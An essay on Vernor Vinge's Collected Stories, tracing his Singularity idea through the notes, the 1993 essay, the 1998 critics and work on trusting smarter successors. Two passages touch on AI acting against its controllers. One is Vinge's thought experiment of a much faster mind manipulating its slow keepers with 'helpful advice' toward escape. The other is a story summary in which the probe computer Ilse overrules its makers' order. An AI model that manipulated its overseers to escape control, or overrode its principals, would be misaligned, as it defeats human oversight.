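# The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge and its notes on the singularity

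## The 2001 collection, its notes, and what Vinge meant by the singularity

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American mathematician and novelist who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University for about thirty years. His science fiction won several Hugo Awards, but many people who have never read it know his idea of the technological Singularity, the point at which technology produces greater-than-human intelligence and earlier models of the future stop working.

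*The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* gathers seventeen of his shorter works along with his own notes, called headnotes when they come before a story and afterwords when they come after it. In several of these notes he presents the Singularity as a practical problem for a writer, because a story about a mind greater than any human one seems to need an author who can work out what that mind would do next. Vinge's best-known passage on the subject was in print by 1987, in a note to one of the stories, although people usually trace the term to a 1993 essay, as Black Gate does in *Vintage Treasures*. It therefore matters which notes are old and which he wrote for the 2001 book.

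### The book

Tor published the collection in November 2001 as a 464-page hardcover edited by James Frenkel, according to Author Wars' entry for *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*. It omits "True Names" and "Grimm's Story", as the Publishers Weekly review of *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* pointed out, although the publisher's description on Barnes & Noble's page for *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* promises all of his short fiction in a single volume. "True Names" is the 1981 novella about hackers in a shared virtual world that first made Vinge's reputation. Tor published it in a separate book in 2001, together with several pieces of nonfiction, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. "Grimm's Story" had become roughly the first half of a novel, *Grimm's World*, in 1969.

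The only substantial new piece was the novella "Fast Times at Fairmont High", which is set in a near-future San Diego and won a Hugo. Of the older stories, Vinge wrote "The Peddler's Apprentice" with Joan D. Vinge, then his wife, and "Just Peace" with William Rupp.

The stories are not in chronological order. The book opens with "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee whose brain is linked to a computer. Vinge (1993), in *Bibliography for Vernor Vinge*, lists "Apartness" first, in the June 1965 issue of the magazine *New Worlds SF*, nine months before "Bookworm, Run!" came out in *Analog*. Some summaries still treat "Bookworm, Run!" as the start of Vinge's career, and *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), a blog essay, calls it his first published story and dates it to 1966. The confusion is understandable, since Vinge was already working on "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, as a senior in high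 school.

### Old notes and new ones

Much of the commentary in the 2001 collection is older than the book. Baen Books had published two paperbacks of Vinge's stories, *True Names and Other Dangers* in November 1987 and *Threats and Other Promises* in November 1988. Vinge's bibliography credits each with "original commentary". The 1987 paperback contained "Bookworm, Run!", "True Names", "The Peddler's Apprentice", "The Ungoverned" and "Long Shot". The 1988 one contained "Apartness", "Conquest by Default", "The Whirligig of Time", "Gemstone", "Just Peace", "Original Sin" and "The Blabber". All of these except "True Names" are in the 2001 collection, where they make up eleven of the seventeen stories.

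The other six are "The Accomplice", "Bomb Scare", "The Science Fair", "Win a Nobel Prize!", "The Barbarian Princess" and "Fast Times at Fairmont High". Neither paperback included them, so Vinge presumably wrote their notes for the 2001 book. In one note, quoted in Kirkus Reviews (2001), he calls "The Accomplice", a 1967 story that foresaw computer animation, a "most irritating combination of embarrassing gaffes and neat insights".

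Vinge seems to have changed some of the older notes when he reprinted them. The 2001 headnote to "Bookworm, Run!" comes at least partly from 1987. In it he recalls that as a boy in the 1950s he "wanted interstellar empires (interplanetary ones at the least)", supercomputers, and effective immortality. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, quoted the same lines from the 1987 paperback in a 1998 mailing-list post, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*. The two texts match word for word through "All seemed possible". The 1987 version, as Yudkowsky gives it, then continues with the "inescapable consequences of unbridled optimism", while in 2001 Vinge wrote that technological success rests on intelligence, which technology might itself increase. Vinge may have moved the lines, since Yudkowsky calls his source a foreword, or Yudkowsky may have shortened the passage.

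The 2001 collection opens with a separate, very short foreword. The contents list at Open Library's *The collected stories of Vernor Vinge* puts it on page 13 and the first story on page 15. A reader's review at LibraryThing's *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* reports that in the foreword Vinge gave about 12,000 words as the ideal length for his short fiction. The same reader reports that in the afterword to "Original Sin" Vinge said the story was for years his favorite of his own. He could have written that in 1988 or in 2001.

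Publishers Weekly observed that Vinge frames many of the stories with the Singularity, and named "The Ungoverned" and "Conquest by Default", which both come from the Baen paperbacks. The reviewer also put "intelligences greater than our own" in quotation marks, a phrase Vinge had been using in print since 1983. So much of the 2001 book's material on the Singularity probably dates from the 1980s.

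### The word from 1982 to 1993

Vinge told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in a 2003 interview that he first used the word in this sense on a panel at AAAI-82, the 1982 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, at Carnegie Mellon University. In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, he said the other participants included the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and the science fiction writers Robert Sheckley and Jim Hogan. He also repeated his argument that earlier inventions had unexpected consequences, but people could understand them once they happened. Mark Twain, brought to the twenty-first century, would understand it within a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. In a world with superhuman minds, ordinary humans would be like the goldfish.

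The comparison with a black hole probably occurred to Vinge while he was speaking. In general relativity, only a few kinds of information about a black hole are available outside it, and he wanted a social or technological counterpart to that. This account comes from his own recollections two decades or more later, in which he said that the term was probably the only thing he had added to existing ideas.

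The first printed version was a 711-word column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, which Vinge calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* gives the column as the earliest citation in its entry for *Singularity*. In it, Vinge was already writing about the problem the idea posed for him as a novelist. He wrote that the prospect of greater intelligences rules out realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future, and that anyone who sets a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

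Four years later he reworked the column's central sentence for a note on page 47 of the 1987 paperback. This time he wrote from his own experience of trying to extrapolate in fiction, when he found himself "precipitated over an abyss". John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, had rejected Vinge's story about a superintelligent human, saying that nobody could write it. The 1993 essay has a third wording of the sentence.

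| Year | Where | What the Singularity is | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | *Omni* column | "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" | Seeing what lies ahead |
| 1987 | Note in *True Names and Other Dangers* | "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied" | Extending present trends |
| 1993 | "The Coming Technological Singularity" | "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules" | The existing models as a whole |

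The 1983 image is about opacity. Strictly, what hides the inside of a black hole is its event horizon, the boundary from within which no light escapes. The 1987 wording is about calculation, and it is closer to what mathematicians mean by a singularity, which SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* explains as a point where a graphed equation veers off towards infinity and ceases to give meaningful results. This is arguably a weaker claim than the 1983 one, because a forecaster whose extrapolations fail may still have other ways of learning something, while an observer outside an event horizon gets no information from inside it.

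In the 1987 sentence, Vinge writes that new models must be applied, but also that the world will pass beyond human understanding, which leaves unclear who would apply them. His fiction contains an answer. Stewart Brand, in *The Singularity*, a chapter from 1999, quotes nearly the same words from the characters in Vinge's *Realtime* stories, which date from 1984 to 1986, with a sentence added: "And those new models are beyond our intelligence." So the new models exist, but humans can't use them. The quotation also suggests that Vinge had the phrase about extrapolation a year or more before he put it in the 1987 paperback.

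By 1993 Vinge's definition no longer mentioned replacement models. *Technological Singularity* (1993), a lightly revised version of the essay, refers to "our old models", which perhaps leaves a little room for others. When Vinge asks what happens a month or two after the event, he answers, "I have only analogies to point to", and then uses analogies to discuss immortality and minds that can copy and merge parts of themselves. He said in 2003 that his opinions had not changed in any substantial way since the early 1980s. That seems right about the cause, which is greater-than-human intelligence in every version, but his account of what people before the singularity can say about what follows it is less settled.

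### The 1993 essay

Vinge presented the essay on March 30–31, 1993, at the VISION-21 Symposium, sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. A slightly changed version ran in *Whole Earth Review* that winter. Vinge opens the abstract by predicting that within thirty years people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that shortly after that "the human era will be ended".

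*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) argues in two parts that human models will fail once there is greater-than-human intelligence. The first part is about speed. Once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will go faster and produce still more intelligent entities, on a still shorter time scale. The second part is an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because the world itself has to run each trial. Humans can run the trials in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Entities that run such simulations faster still would be as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. The conclusion depends mostly on this second part, because speed alone would bring the future sooner without making it any harder to understand. The claim that human models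 fail therefore requires the gap between humans and animals to be the right comparison.

Vinge lists four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

- Computers may become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, may wake up as a single superhuman entity.
- The interfaces between people and computers may become so intimate that one can reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent.
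- Biology may find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

In the Lightspeed interview, Vinge counted at least five. The extra one was "Digital Gaia", a network of all the microprocessors embedded in the world's objects, and he found it the most alien.

All the routes on the 1993 list except the biological one depend largely on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement of hardware over the preceding decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within the next thirty. To avoid the same criticism, Vinge gave calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

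Vinge also described what would prove him wrong. At an August 1992 workshop held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, most participants thought that hardware would match the human brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If that last group or the philosophers who doubted machine thought were right, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s. Nothing would ever wake up, and people would enjoy a golden age that was also an end of progress. He did not consider laws and treaties an obstacle. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a government which forbids one merely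 ensures that someone else gets it first.

Vinge found two main precursors. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, in a 1958 tribute to his colleague John von Neumann, recalled a conversation about ever faster technological progress and the approach of "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Von Neumann had therefore used the word a quarter of a century before the *Omni* column. Vinge objected that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, only faster. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it there would be a glut of technical riches that nobody ever properly absorbed.

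Others have often missed this distinction. In 1999, an article in *Dr. Dobb's Journal* defined the Singularity by the rapid pace of change and the curves of processing power, and Yudkowsky wrote to the magazine to complain. In his letter, which he reposted in *Re: What is the singularity?* (2001), he quoted the passage from page 47 and insisted that the word means the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the resulting breakdown of prediction. He dated the first use of the term to the 1987 book, four years too late.

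The statistician I. J. Good had come closer to Vinge's idea in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge accepted the idea of an intelligence explosion but rejected Good's proviso. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees. Good also wrote only about machines, whereas in most of the routes Vinge described, humans are part of what becomes superhuman.

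Vinge calls the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, or IA. It means raising human intelligence by joining a brain or a person closely to computers, rather than building a separate artificial mind. He counted any improvement in people's ability to find information and pass it on as, in some sense, a gain over natural intelligence, and he thought IA was probably an easier route than AI. IA also qualifies the claim that the future is unknowable. In the Lightspeed interview, Vinge recalled a friend in robotics who accepted everything about the Singularity except that it would be unintelligible, since it would not be so to anyone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", as the friend intended to do. Vinge agreed that the world afterwards would be unintelligible "to the likes of you and me" but not to the people whose minds had grown along with it. In the headnote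 to "Bookworm, Run!" he uses the same two terms to explain that in 1962 he was attempting a story about amplified intelligence, not artificial intelligence.

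## "Bookworm, Run!" and the claim that no one can write a mind greater than their own

"Bookworm, Run!" takes place in 1984, as Vinge imagined it when he was a teenager in the early 1960s. The bookworm is Norman Simmons, a chimpanzee whose brain has a radio link to an experimental computer. The scientists in charge have accidentally connected him to Files Central as well. This databank holds everything the US government knows, including its secrets, and the Library of Congress takes up barely a tenth of it.

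In the opening pages, which Barnes & Noble reprints, facts come to Norman as if he were remembering them, and too many come at once. When he passes a cargo vehicle in a tunnel, its maintenance manual runs through his head. At a hidden door that opens only to a spoken code, he searches his memory for the code and gets a secret report on the mathematics of such codes. He screams, stops the flow of information, and finds the right phrase just in time. Then he steals a small plane. He can recall the manual's warning against climbing without enough speed, but he climbs too steeply anyway to clear a fence, and the plane falls.

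Norman has more information than any human being and the judgment of a bright child. He packs for his escape by wrapping his favorite books, a typewriter and a spare pair of Bermuda shorts in a bedsheet. His one superhuman feat is to discover and identify Soviet agents living in the nearby town by putting together scattered facts from the files. He hopes they will get him to Canada. The Americans capture the agents, but Norman keeps running until he is out of the link's range, where he becomes an ordinary chimpanzee again.

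The officials decide never to try the experiment on a human, because a person with Norman's link might conquer the world. Then they read the captured agents' memories and learn that the Soviet Union has already done the experiment on a dog and plans to enhance one of its leaders next. The Americans now feel they have to go ahead with a human subject.

This is the 1993 essay's argument about bans, in which competition makes it futile for any one government to hold back. Vinge's example there is the law in Frank Herbert's *Dune* against machines that resemble the human mind, and he doesn't mention the story. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), a copy of the essay with annotated sources, he cites "Bookworm, Run!" twice for other purposes, first as one of the works that spread awareness of the coming change from the 1960s onward, and then as an example of science fiction's old dream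 of linking brains directly to computers.

The story also supports a narrower conclusion than the essay does. Its two governments hide their programs from each other, and one learns the truth only by catching spies, so we can't learn much from it about what would happen if each side could inspect the other's laboratories. In 1998 Vinge sketched a grimmer version in which each of two states believes that the first to reach superintelligence will win for good. They spy on each other with ever better technology until the race comes down to a final few hours of very risky decisions. He thought that might cause a real extinction.

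### The headnote, the afterword and Campbell's letter

In the headnote to "Bookworm, Run!", Vinge recalls that he originally wanted to write about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. The animal experiments were only part of the background. When he explained the plot to his younger sister, who was in tenth grade, she said, "Except for the part about the chimpanzee, it sounds pretty dull." He saw that she had a point, and that the chimpanzee story had an obvious ending. He thought that once it had made him famous, he could write "the important story, the one with a human hero."

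Vinge never wrote the sequel to "Bookworm, Run!" about the first human with amplified intelligence. In the afterword, as worded in the 1987 paperback, he says that he once tried something similar and sent it to John W. Campbell, who had bought "Bookworm, Run!" for *Analog*. Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that a writer should keep superhuman characters offstage or find some way to limit them. He doesn't describe the rejected story, so it is hard to know how much of the problem was the subject and how much was the young writer's manuscript.

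Vinge's sister's advice had kept him clear of the problem, because a human can write a chimpanzee raised to roughly human intelligence. A reviewer at The Alexandrian, a review site, makes a similar point, saying that Vinge approaches the Singularity indirectly by putting unusual limits on Norman and his technology. But the reviewer also attributes to the story an idea that appears in the afterword, that a superhuman intellect must be incomprehensible. In the story itself, Norman's thoughts and motives are easy to follow.

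The reason may be how Vinge first conceived the experiment. In the headnote, he remembers asking what memory is besides information retrieval, and then why hardware couldn't augment human reason. But memory and reasoning are different things. Norman's memory grows enormously and his reasoning much less, so he can know how to fly a plane and still crash it.

### From the character to the future

In the afterword Vinge gets from Campbell's letter to the future of the human race in a few sentences. Written out, the argument has two steps:

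1. To write a mind's choices, an author must be able to produce them. Anyone who could produce the choices of a much greater mind would already have such a mind, so nobody can write one.
2. To forecast a world run by such minds, a forecaster must also work out what they will choose. The forecaster therefore fails for the same reason as the author.

The 1993 essay follows the same progression. Vinge suggests that writers of "hard" science fiction were the first to feel the effects of the Singularity, because their job is to tell specific stories about what technology may do. They increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future".

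How much the first step covers depends on the kind of greater mind. Vinge uses "weak superhumanity" to mean a mind of human quality that runs much faster than a human one. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for them. After a few of the prisoner's years, he argues, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

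Strong superhumanity is a difference in kind. Vinge admits that it is hard to say precisely what it would be like, and explains it by imagining a dog whose mind has been enormously sped up. He doubts that "a thousand years of doggy living", which would take about nine hours at the prisoner's speed, would produce any human kind of insight. He allows that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind first might change the result. In 1998 he applied the same distinction to uploads, meaning human minds copied into computers. He wrote that copies that were merely run faster would look superhuman from outside but would not become much greater within themselves.

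An author can do quite a lot with weak superhumanity. The novelist Larry Niven pointed out that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. An author who spends ninety days on a decision that the character makes in eight seconds has about a million times as long to think, the same ratio as in Vinge's example of the prisoner. But an author can do this for only a few decisions. A mind running a million times faster than ours would live through about 19,000 years in a week, and no author can work out what it would have learned or invented by the end.

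Yudkowsky, who has also written fiction, named the first step Vinge's Law and rephrased it as the rule that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. He described three ways to cheat. An author can go back and plant the materials for a solution in earlier chapters, while the character has to improvise. The author can also pick only puzzles that the character is able to solve, or make a plan that merely seems brilliant succeed, although many such plans fail in life. Yudkowsky writes that an author can get out more intelligence than went in as labor but "cannot get something for nothing," and he thinks these tricks stretch the law without breaking it.

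That seems about right for a mind somewhat better than the author's. The tricks help less with a strongly superhuman one, because each starts from an idea that a human author can have or at least recognize as clever. An author could also borrow better ideas. A novelist who plays poor chess can give a character the moves of a grandmaster or a computer, and the games will be excellent. The first premise should therefore be amended slightly to require that the author be able to produce the choices or get them from somewhere. This doesn't change Campbell's verdict if there is no greater mind to borrow from yet.

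The second step is weaker. A novelist has to put particular decisions on the page, while a forecaster can often manage with the outcome.

### Predicting a stronger chess player

Yudkowsky's term for this situation is Vingean uncertainty. It means being unable to predict a smarter agent's exact actions while still being able to predict that it will reach its goals. Chess makes a good example because its rating system, Elo, turns a difference in skill into a forecast. If a player is rated D points above an opponent, the player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

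1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Suppose a club player rated 1600 faces someone rated 2000. The difference is 400, so the stronger player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Over a hundred games the club player should expect to lose by roughly 91 points to 9.

Suppose the club player could also predict every move the stronger player would make. Against any other opponent rated 2000, the club player could then choose the stronger player's move at each turn and score about 0.5, but the expected score from the club player's rating is 0.09. So the club player can't predict all the moves. Yudkowsky makes the same argument about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997: anyone who knew exactly where it would move could play equally good chess.

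The argument rules out only complete prediction. A weak player can guess many of a strong player's moves, such as obvious recaptures, and can often see afterwards why a surprising move was good. But the weak player can't guess correctly at the points that decide the game.

The confident forecast in chess depends on knowing that the opponent wants to win and on having a rating based on a long record of earlier games. With a new kind of mind, people might have neither. They would have to know what it was trying to achieve before they could use its competence to predict anything. The goals of such minds became one of the main subjects when other people took up Vinge's claim.

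### The critics of 1998

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson thought conversations about the Singularity wandered too much to test the idea properly. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, and 13 did, as he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Vinge answered them, and everyone then argued for two weeks in September on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical technological change.

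The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three claims that Vinge had run together: that progress would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would arrive, and that what followed would be unpredictable. He accepted that the first two might be true without the third. He pointed out that unpredictability is a very strong claim, since it means that people cannot know about the world after the Singularity, not just that they don't know yet. If so, nobody would have reason to try to make the Singularity go well, because nobody could tell what effect their efforts would have.

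Bostrom's own method was to predict the future from the goals of superintelligences. He argued that humans will create the first superintelligences, or become them, and so should be able to influence what they value. A being with very advanced technology will reshape the world to fit its values, whether those favor pleasure or as many park benches as possible. The future may therefore contain a limited number of "tracks", each ending in the state that best satisfies some plausible value. He also expected that a superintelligence would colonize space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, more or less whatever happened.

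This is the chess forecast on a cosmic scale, and it also depends on knowing what the player wants. Bostrom acknowledged that a serious mistake could give a superintelligence values its makers never intended. He also accepted that people who knew the dominant value might still be unable to calculate which arrangement of matter would maximize it, or to imagine what living there would feel like. The method can rule out many futures, but it can't answer much of what a novelist would want to know.

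Hanson attacked the comparison with animals. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand people mainly because it can't think abstractly. Humans can, thanks to general language, and they also have sciences of the mind that apply to minds unlike their own. Groups of people already understand things that no single member does. He thought the view "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual" rather than ending at a sharp horizon. He complained that "unknowable" had become a mental block for many intelligent people and that some of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried to think past it, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

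Hal Finney (1998), a programmer on the list, was willing to accept an even harsher comparison, with insects. A butterfly doesn't understand human society, but it treats people as large animals to avoid, which is good enough for many of its purposes. Lice and cockroaches do very well around humans. By analogy, we might correctly predict the few things about superhuman minds that matter most to us. It's a clever reply, but insects got their successful habits from natural selection over vast numbers of generations. Humans meeting a superhuman mind for the first time would have no such history.

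In his reply, Vinge noted that people used to doubt that anyone could build a machine equal to a human, but now most objected to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favored the strong version of the claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible. He was prepared to defend a considerably weaker claim than that the world would pass beyond human understanding, namely that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He also agreed that people should speculate about superhumans, and said that doing so would be a matter of life and death if the change came slowly.

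He then described a superhuman that a person could imagine fairly well. Its conscious part might be no deeper than a human's, but it would draw on vast unconscious processes that gathered and compared information, giving it extraordinarily good intuition. This matters for the first step as well as the second. A human author could write the conscious part of such a creature and stipulate that its hunches were right, which is close to the third of Yudkowsky's tricks. Norman Simmons is a crude early example, with an ordinary conscious self and billions of facts that reach it from below consciousness. In that respect, the story Vinge wrote in his teens is closer to his 1998 view than the afterword is.

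Hanson was partly satisfied. On September 7 he wrote that Vinge evidently didn't mean "unknowable" literally, although for some reason Vinge still liked the word. They still disagreed about timing. Most thoughtful people would grant that descendants a billion years from now might be hard to imagine, but Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman AIs. Nine days later Vinge restated his two basic points, that superhuman intelligence was plausible and that progress would then be harder to understand, and said that they did not specify what the world would be like afterwards. Hanson replied, "O.K. Uncle." He had wanted a specific theory to criticize, and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans.

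Vinge's Law is also compatible with the exception Vinge made in the Lightspeed interview for people whose intelligence rises along with the change. The law concerns a character's intelligence relative to the author's, so an amplified author could write an amplified character. On this view, Campbell was right about every writer he could have published but might be wrong about some later ones.

### Yudkowsky and the smarter successor

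Yudkowsky also commented in Hanson's discussion. At eighteen, he wrote that he "learned how I would be spending the rest of my life" when he read *True Names*. The title could refer to the novella or to the 1987 paperback named after it. He probably meant the paperback, or was at least influenced as much by its notes as by the novella, because the passages he quoted in his posts about the Singularity came from Vinge's commentary on "Bookworm, Run!".

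At that time Yudkowsky believed that the Singularity was both certain and good, and said he would side with it over humanity if he had to choose. Vinge wrote that he felt "great emotional resonance" with this, and that the feeling ought to make him careful. He observed that many successful ideologies had claimed that something was both good and inevitable, whether or not either was true. Yudkowsky later abandoned his early confidence and spent much of his career working on how to keep a superintelligence from causing a disaster.

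Part of that work turned Vinge's problem for novelists into a technical one. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, asked how an agent could justifiably trust a successor smarter than itself. The agent can't check the successor's decisions in advance, for the same reason that the club player can't list the stronger player's moves, so it has to reason about them in general. It might, for example, build a successor that acts only when it can prove that an action serves the agent's goals, but then the agent must believe that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An agent that relies on such proofs can therefore approve a successor that reasons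 in a weaker system than its own, but not one that reasons in the same system. Each generation would have to trust less powerful mathematics than the one before, even though it is meant to be smarter. Fallenstein and Soares described partial ways around this obstacle and left the general problem open.

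## How the other stories keep superhuman minds out of view

In the afterword to "Bookworm, Run!", Vinge reports Campbell's verdict that nobody can write a superhuman character, then gives writers some practical advice. They can keep such characters offstage, show them as children, as Wilmar Shiras did in *Children of the Atom*, or disguise them, as Campbell did in "The Idealists". Vinge adds that a writer can wait until the superhuman is senile, which he had seen an episode of the television comedy *Quark* do to amusing effect. He says Campbell never mentioned this last possibility to him, which suggests that the others came partly from Campbell.

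Vinge's 1983 *Omni* column adds one more device, a nuclear war, which he says writers need in the background of any story set more than a century ahead. Most of the other stories in the collection fit one of these descriptions, but this classification is retrospective. Eleven of the seventeen stories came out between 1965 and 1975, before Vinge had published either statement. Nuclear wars were also common in the science fiction of those years, so he could have written about one without a theory of the Singularity. Vinge did tell Blaschke that the idea had affected his fiction "almost from the beginning", though he was looking back over nearly forty years.

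### Progress interrupted

"Apartness" (1965) is set after a world war has destroyed the northern hemisphere. Brown (2024), in *Gems From a Master of SF*, describes it as an ironic look at what happens to colonies once the colonial powers are gone. "Conquest by Default" (1968) returns to the same ruined Earth, where the Mikin, visitors from another star, offer the survivors a place in Mikin society, which has no governments. Brown calls the Mikin human, but they are aliens. They think the offer is merciful, but accepting it would destroy the survivors' way of life a second time. "The Whirligig of Time" (1974) also has a nuclear war in its past.

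The war explains why Earth is backward, but not why the Mikin, who can travel between the stars, haven't produced minds greater than their own. Vinge later told Blaschke that he found it hard to imagine any plausible interstellar civilization that had not yet reached a singularity, and that writing about one takes "some almost fantastical assumptions".

It is also unclear how long a war would delay the singularity. *Chapter 3* of Robotics Through Science Fiction (2019), which uses Vinge's "Long Shot" to teach robotics, reprints the story with what is evidently his headnote. In it he doubts that war alone could destroy humanity or "bring a permanent halt to our slide into the Singularity". He thinks that might take both a war that smashed technology and a long natural catastrophe.

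In the Lightspeed interview, Vinge said the novelist David Weber had persuaded him that if anyone survived a collapse, parts of the Earth would return to the technology of 1800 to 1900 within a human lifetime. The survivors would know that industrial civilization was possible, which their ancestors had not known for tens of thousands of years. They could also mine the ruins of cities, which Vinge thought would be richer than most natural ores. He made an exception for fossil fuels and stressed that such a collapse would kill most people.

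Suppose the survivors of a war take eighty years to recover to the level of 1900. Vinge's latest date for the Singularity is 2030, 130 years after 1900. If the second climb from that level took as long as the first, the survivors' descendants would reach the Singularity about two centuries after the war, though a small population without cheap coal might need longer. A war therefore seems enough to explain the absence of superhuman minds in a story set a century or two ahead, but not nearly enough in one that spans millennia.

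"The Peddler's Apprentice" (1975) covers much more time and has a second obstacle to progress. The peddler sleeps for centuries in suspended animation and wakes to meddle in whatever society he finds. This time, a world government that fears change has kept the Earth stagnant, and he decides to upset it. The Alexandrian points out that the reader gets a primitive's view of the Singularity, since the main character is a simple young man who understands little of what the peddler can do. In the background, civilizations rise and then either fall or disappear into the Singularity.

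Vinge later argued that competition makes bans futile. The government in this story is an exception because it rules the whole world and has no competing states. Its competitor is the peddler, who arrives from another age.

Vinge wrote "The Ungoverned" (1985) after the *Omni* column, and by then he was using the method deliberately. The story belongs to a series about "bobbles", impenetrable spheres inside which time stops. Mark Olson summarizes the series in *Singularity: Vernor Vinge*, a survey for the New England Science Fiction Association. In the first novel, *The Peace War*, the owners of the invention use it to seize power and hold back progress for about fifty years. "The Ungoverned" takes place some decades after their fall, when progress has resumed. About a century later humanity vanishes. The second novel, *Marooned in Realtime*, is set some fifty million years after that and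 follows people who were inside bobbles at the time. Through them, Vinge can write about the approach to the Singularity and its aftermath while leaving out the part he couldn't write. The characters argue about what happened, and Vinge never settles it.

### Children, agents and a failing machine

The superior beings in "Bomb Scare" (1970) are children, as the afterword recommends. A child of a much greater species can have terrible weapons and still act from motives that any parent would recognize. As with Norman Simmons, this limits the character's judgment but not its power.

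In "Just Peace" (1971), Earth teleports an agent to a colony world whose inhabitants would rather fight for dominance than prepare for coming earthquakes. He is identical to an agent the colonists murdered shortly before. Earth can evidently copy people and send them between worlds, but the reader meets only the copy, an ordinary man in a spy adventure, and never whoever or whatever makes the decisions on Earth.

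"Original Sin" (1972) uses the same method with more skill. Olson reads its human society as one that has already passed through the Singularity, and he admires how little Vinge explains. The reader can tell that the technology is far beyond ours but never learns how it works. Someone asks in passing, "remember spaceships?", so people must now travel between the stars in some other way. The main character has a device that looks like a pile of cloth with sparkling lights in it, and he works it by folding and fingering it. He is afraid to use it because the human police might detect him, and he would know they had when he started having very bad luck.

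The aliens in the story are far more intelligent than humans, but they live only about two years before their young eat them. Even so, they have reached roughly twentieth-century technology. They have hired the main character to lengthen their lives, and if he succeeds they may surpass humanity. Vinge has again found a limit that lets him write about superior minds, but here the plot is about whether someone should remove it.

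"Long Shot" (1972) most closely matches the afterword's joke about senility. Its main character is Ilse, the computer of a probe that Earth sends to Alpha Centauri shortly before the sun brightens and all contact ends. The voyage takes ten thousand years. Ilse is formidable at the start. As she passes close to the sun, she receives an order to fire her engines thirteen seconds too early. She has four seconds to decide what to do, and she correctly overrules her makers.

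For the long cruise Ilse divides her mind into three parts, and two of the three must agree on any important decision. The parts check one another for what Vinge calls "senile decay". But they don't regularly check her library of stored programs, because her designers judged, wrongly, that checking the programs would damage them more than aging would. The magnetic patterns fade, and the least used programs go first. By the time Ilse notices, she has lost all record of what she is supposed to do after landing. She saves the rest by copying each program out and back every seventy years. When she reassembles herself for the arrival, a third of her components have failed.

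She recovers the mission partly by reasoning and partly because her makers planned for such a failure. She works out that much of her body is impure ice with wires leading into it. After landing, with nothing else to try, she lets the ice warm. A piece of metal expands and closes a circuit to a backup memory, which holds instructions to warm a tank of amniotic fluid and begin growing what is clearly a human child. The instructions arrive on a schedule, and she expects to learn more in nine months.

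Ilse was probably never the sort of mind Vinge later thought impossible to write. She calculates much faster than a person, but her wishes are simple and the reader can follow every decision. Robotics Through Science Fiction gives the story an A-plus for realism and compares her to Deep Space One, a NASA probe launched in 1998 that diagnosed its own faults and worked around them. The suspense also has little to do with her intelligence. The reader can trust her competence but, unlike the weaker player in the chess example, doesn't know her goal, and neither does Ilse.

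### The Zones of Thought

By the time he wrote "The Blabber" (1988), Vinge had a theory of the problem, and he solved it by changing the laws of nature. The story introduces the Zones of Thought, a version of our galaxy in which the highest possible intelligence depends on where one is. From the center outwards, the zones are:

- **The Unthinking Depths**, where even human-level intelligence is impossible. A human crew that flew in would gradually lose the ability to think.
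- **The Slow Zone**, which includes Earth. Human minds work here, but superhuman ones do not, and nothing can travel faster than light.
- **The Beyond**, where ships can travel faster than light and machines are much more capable.
- **The Transcend**, where superhuman minds are possible and some are practically gods.

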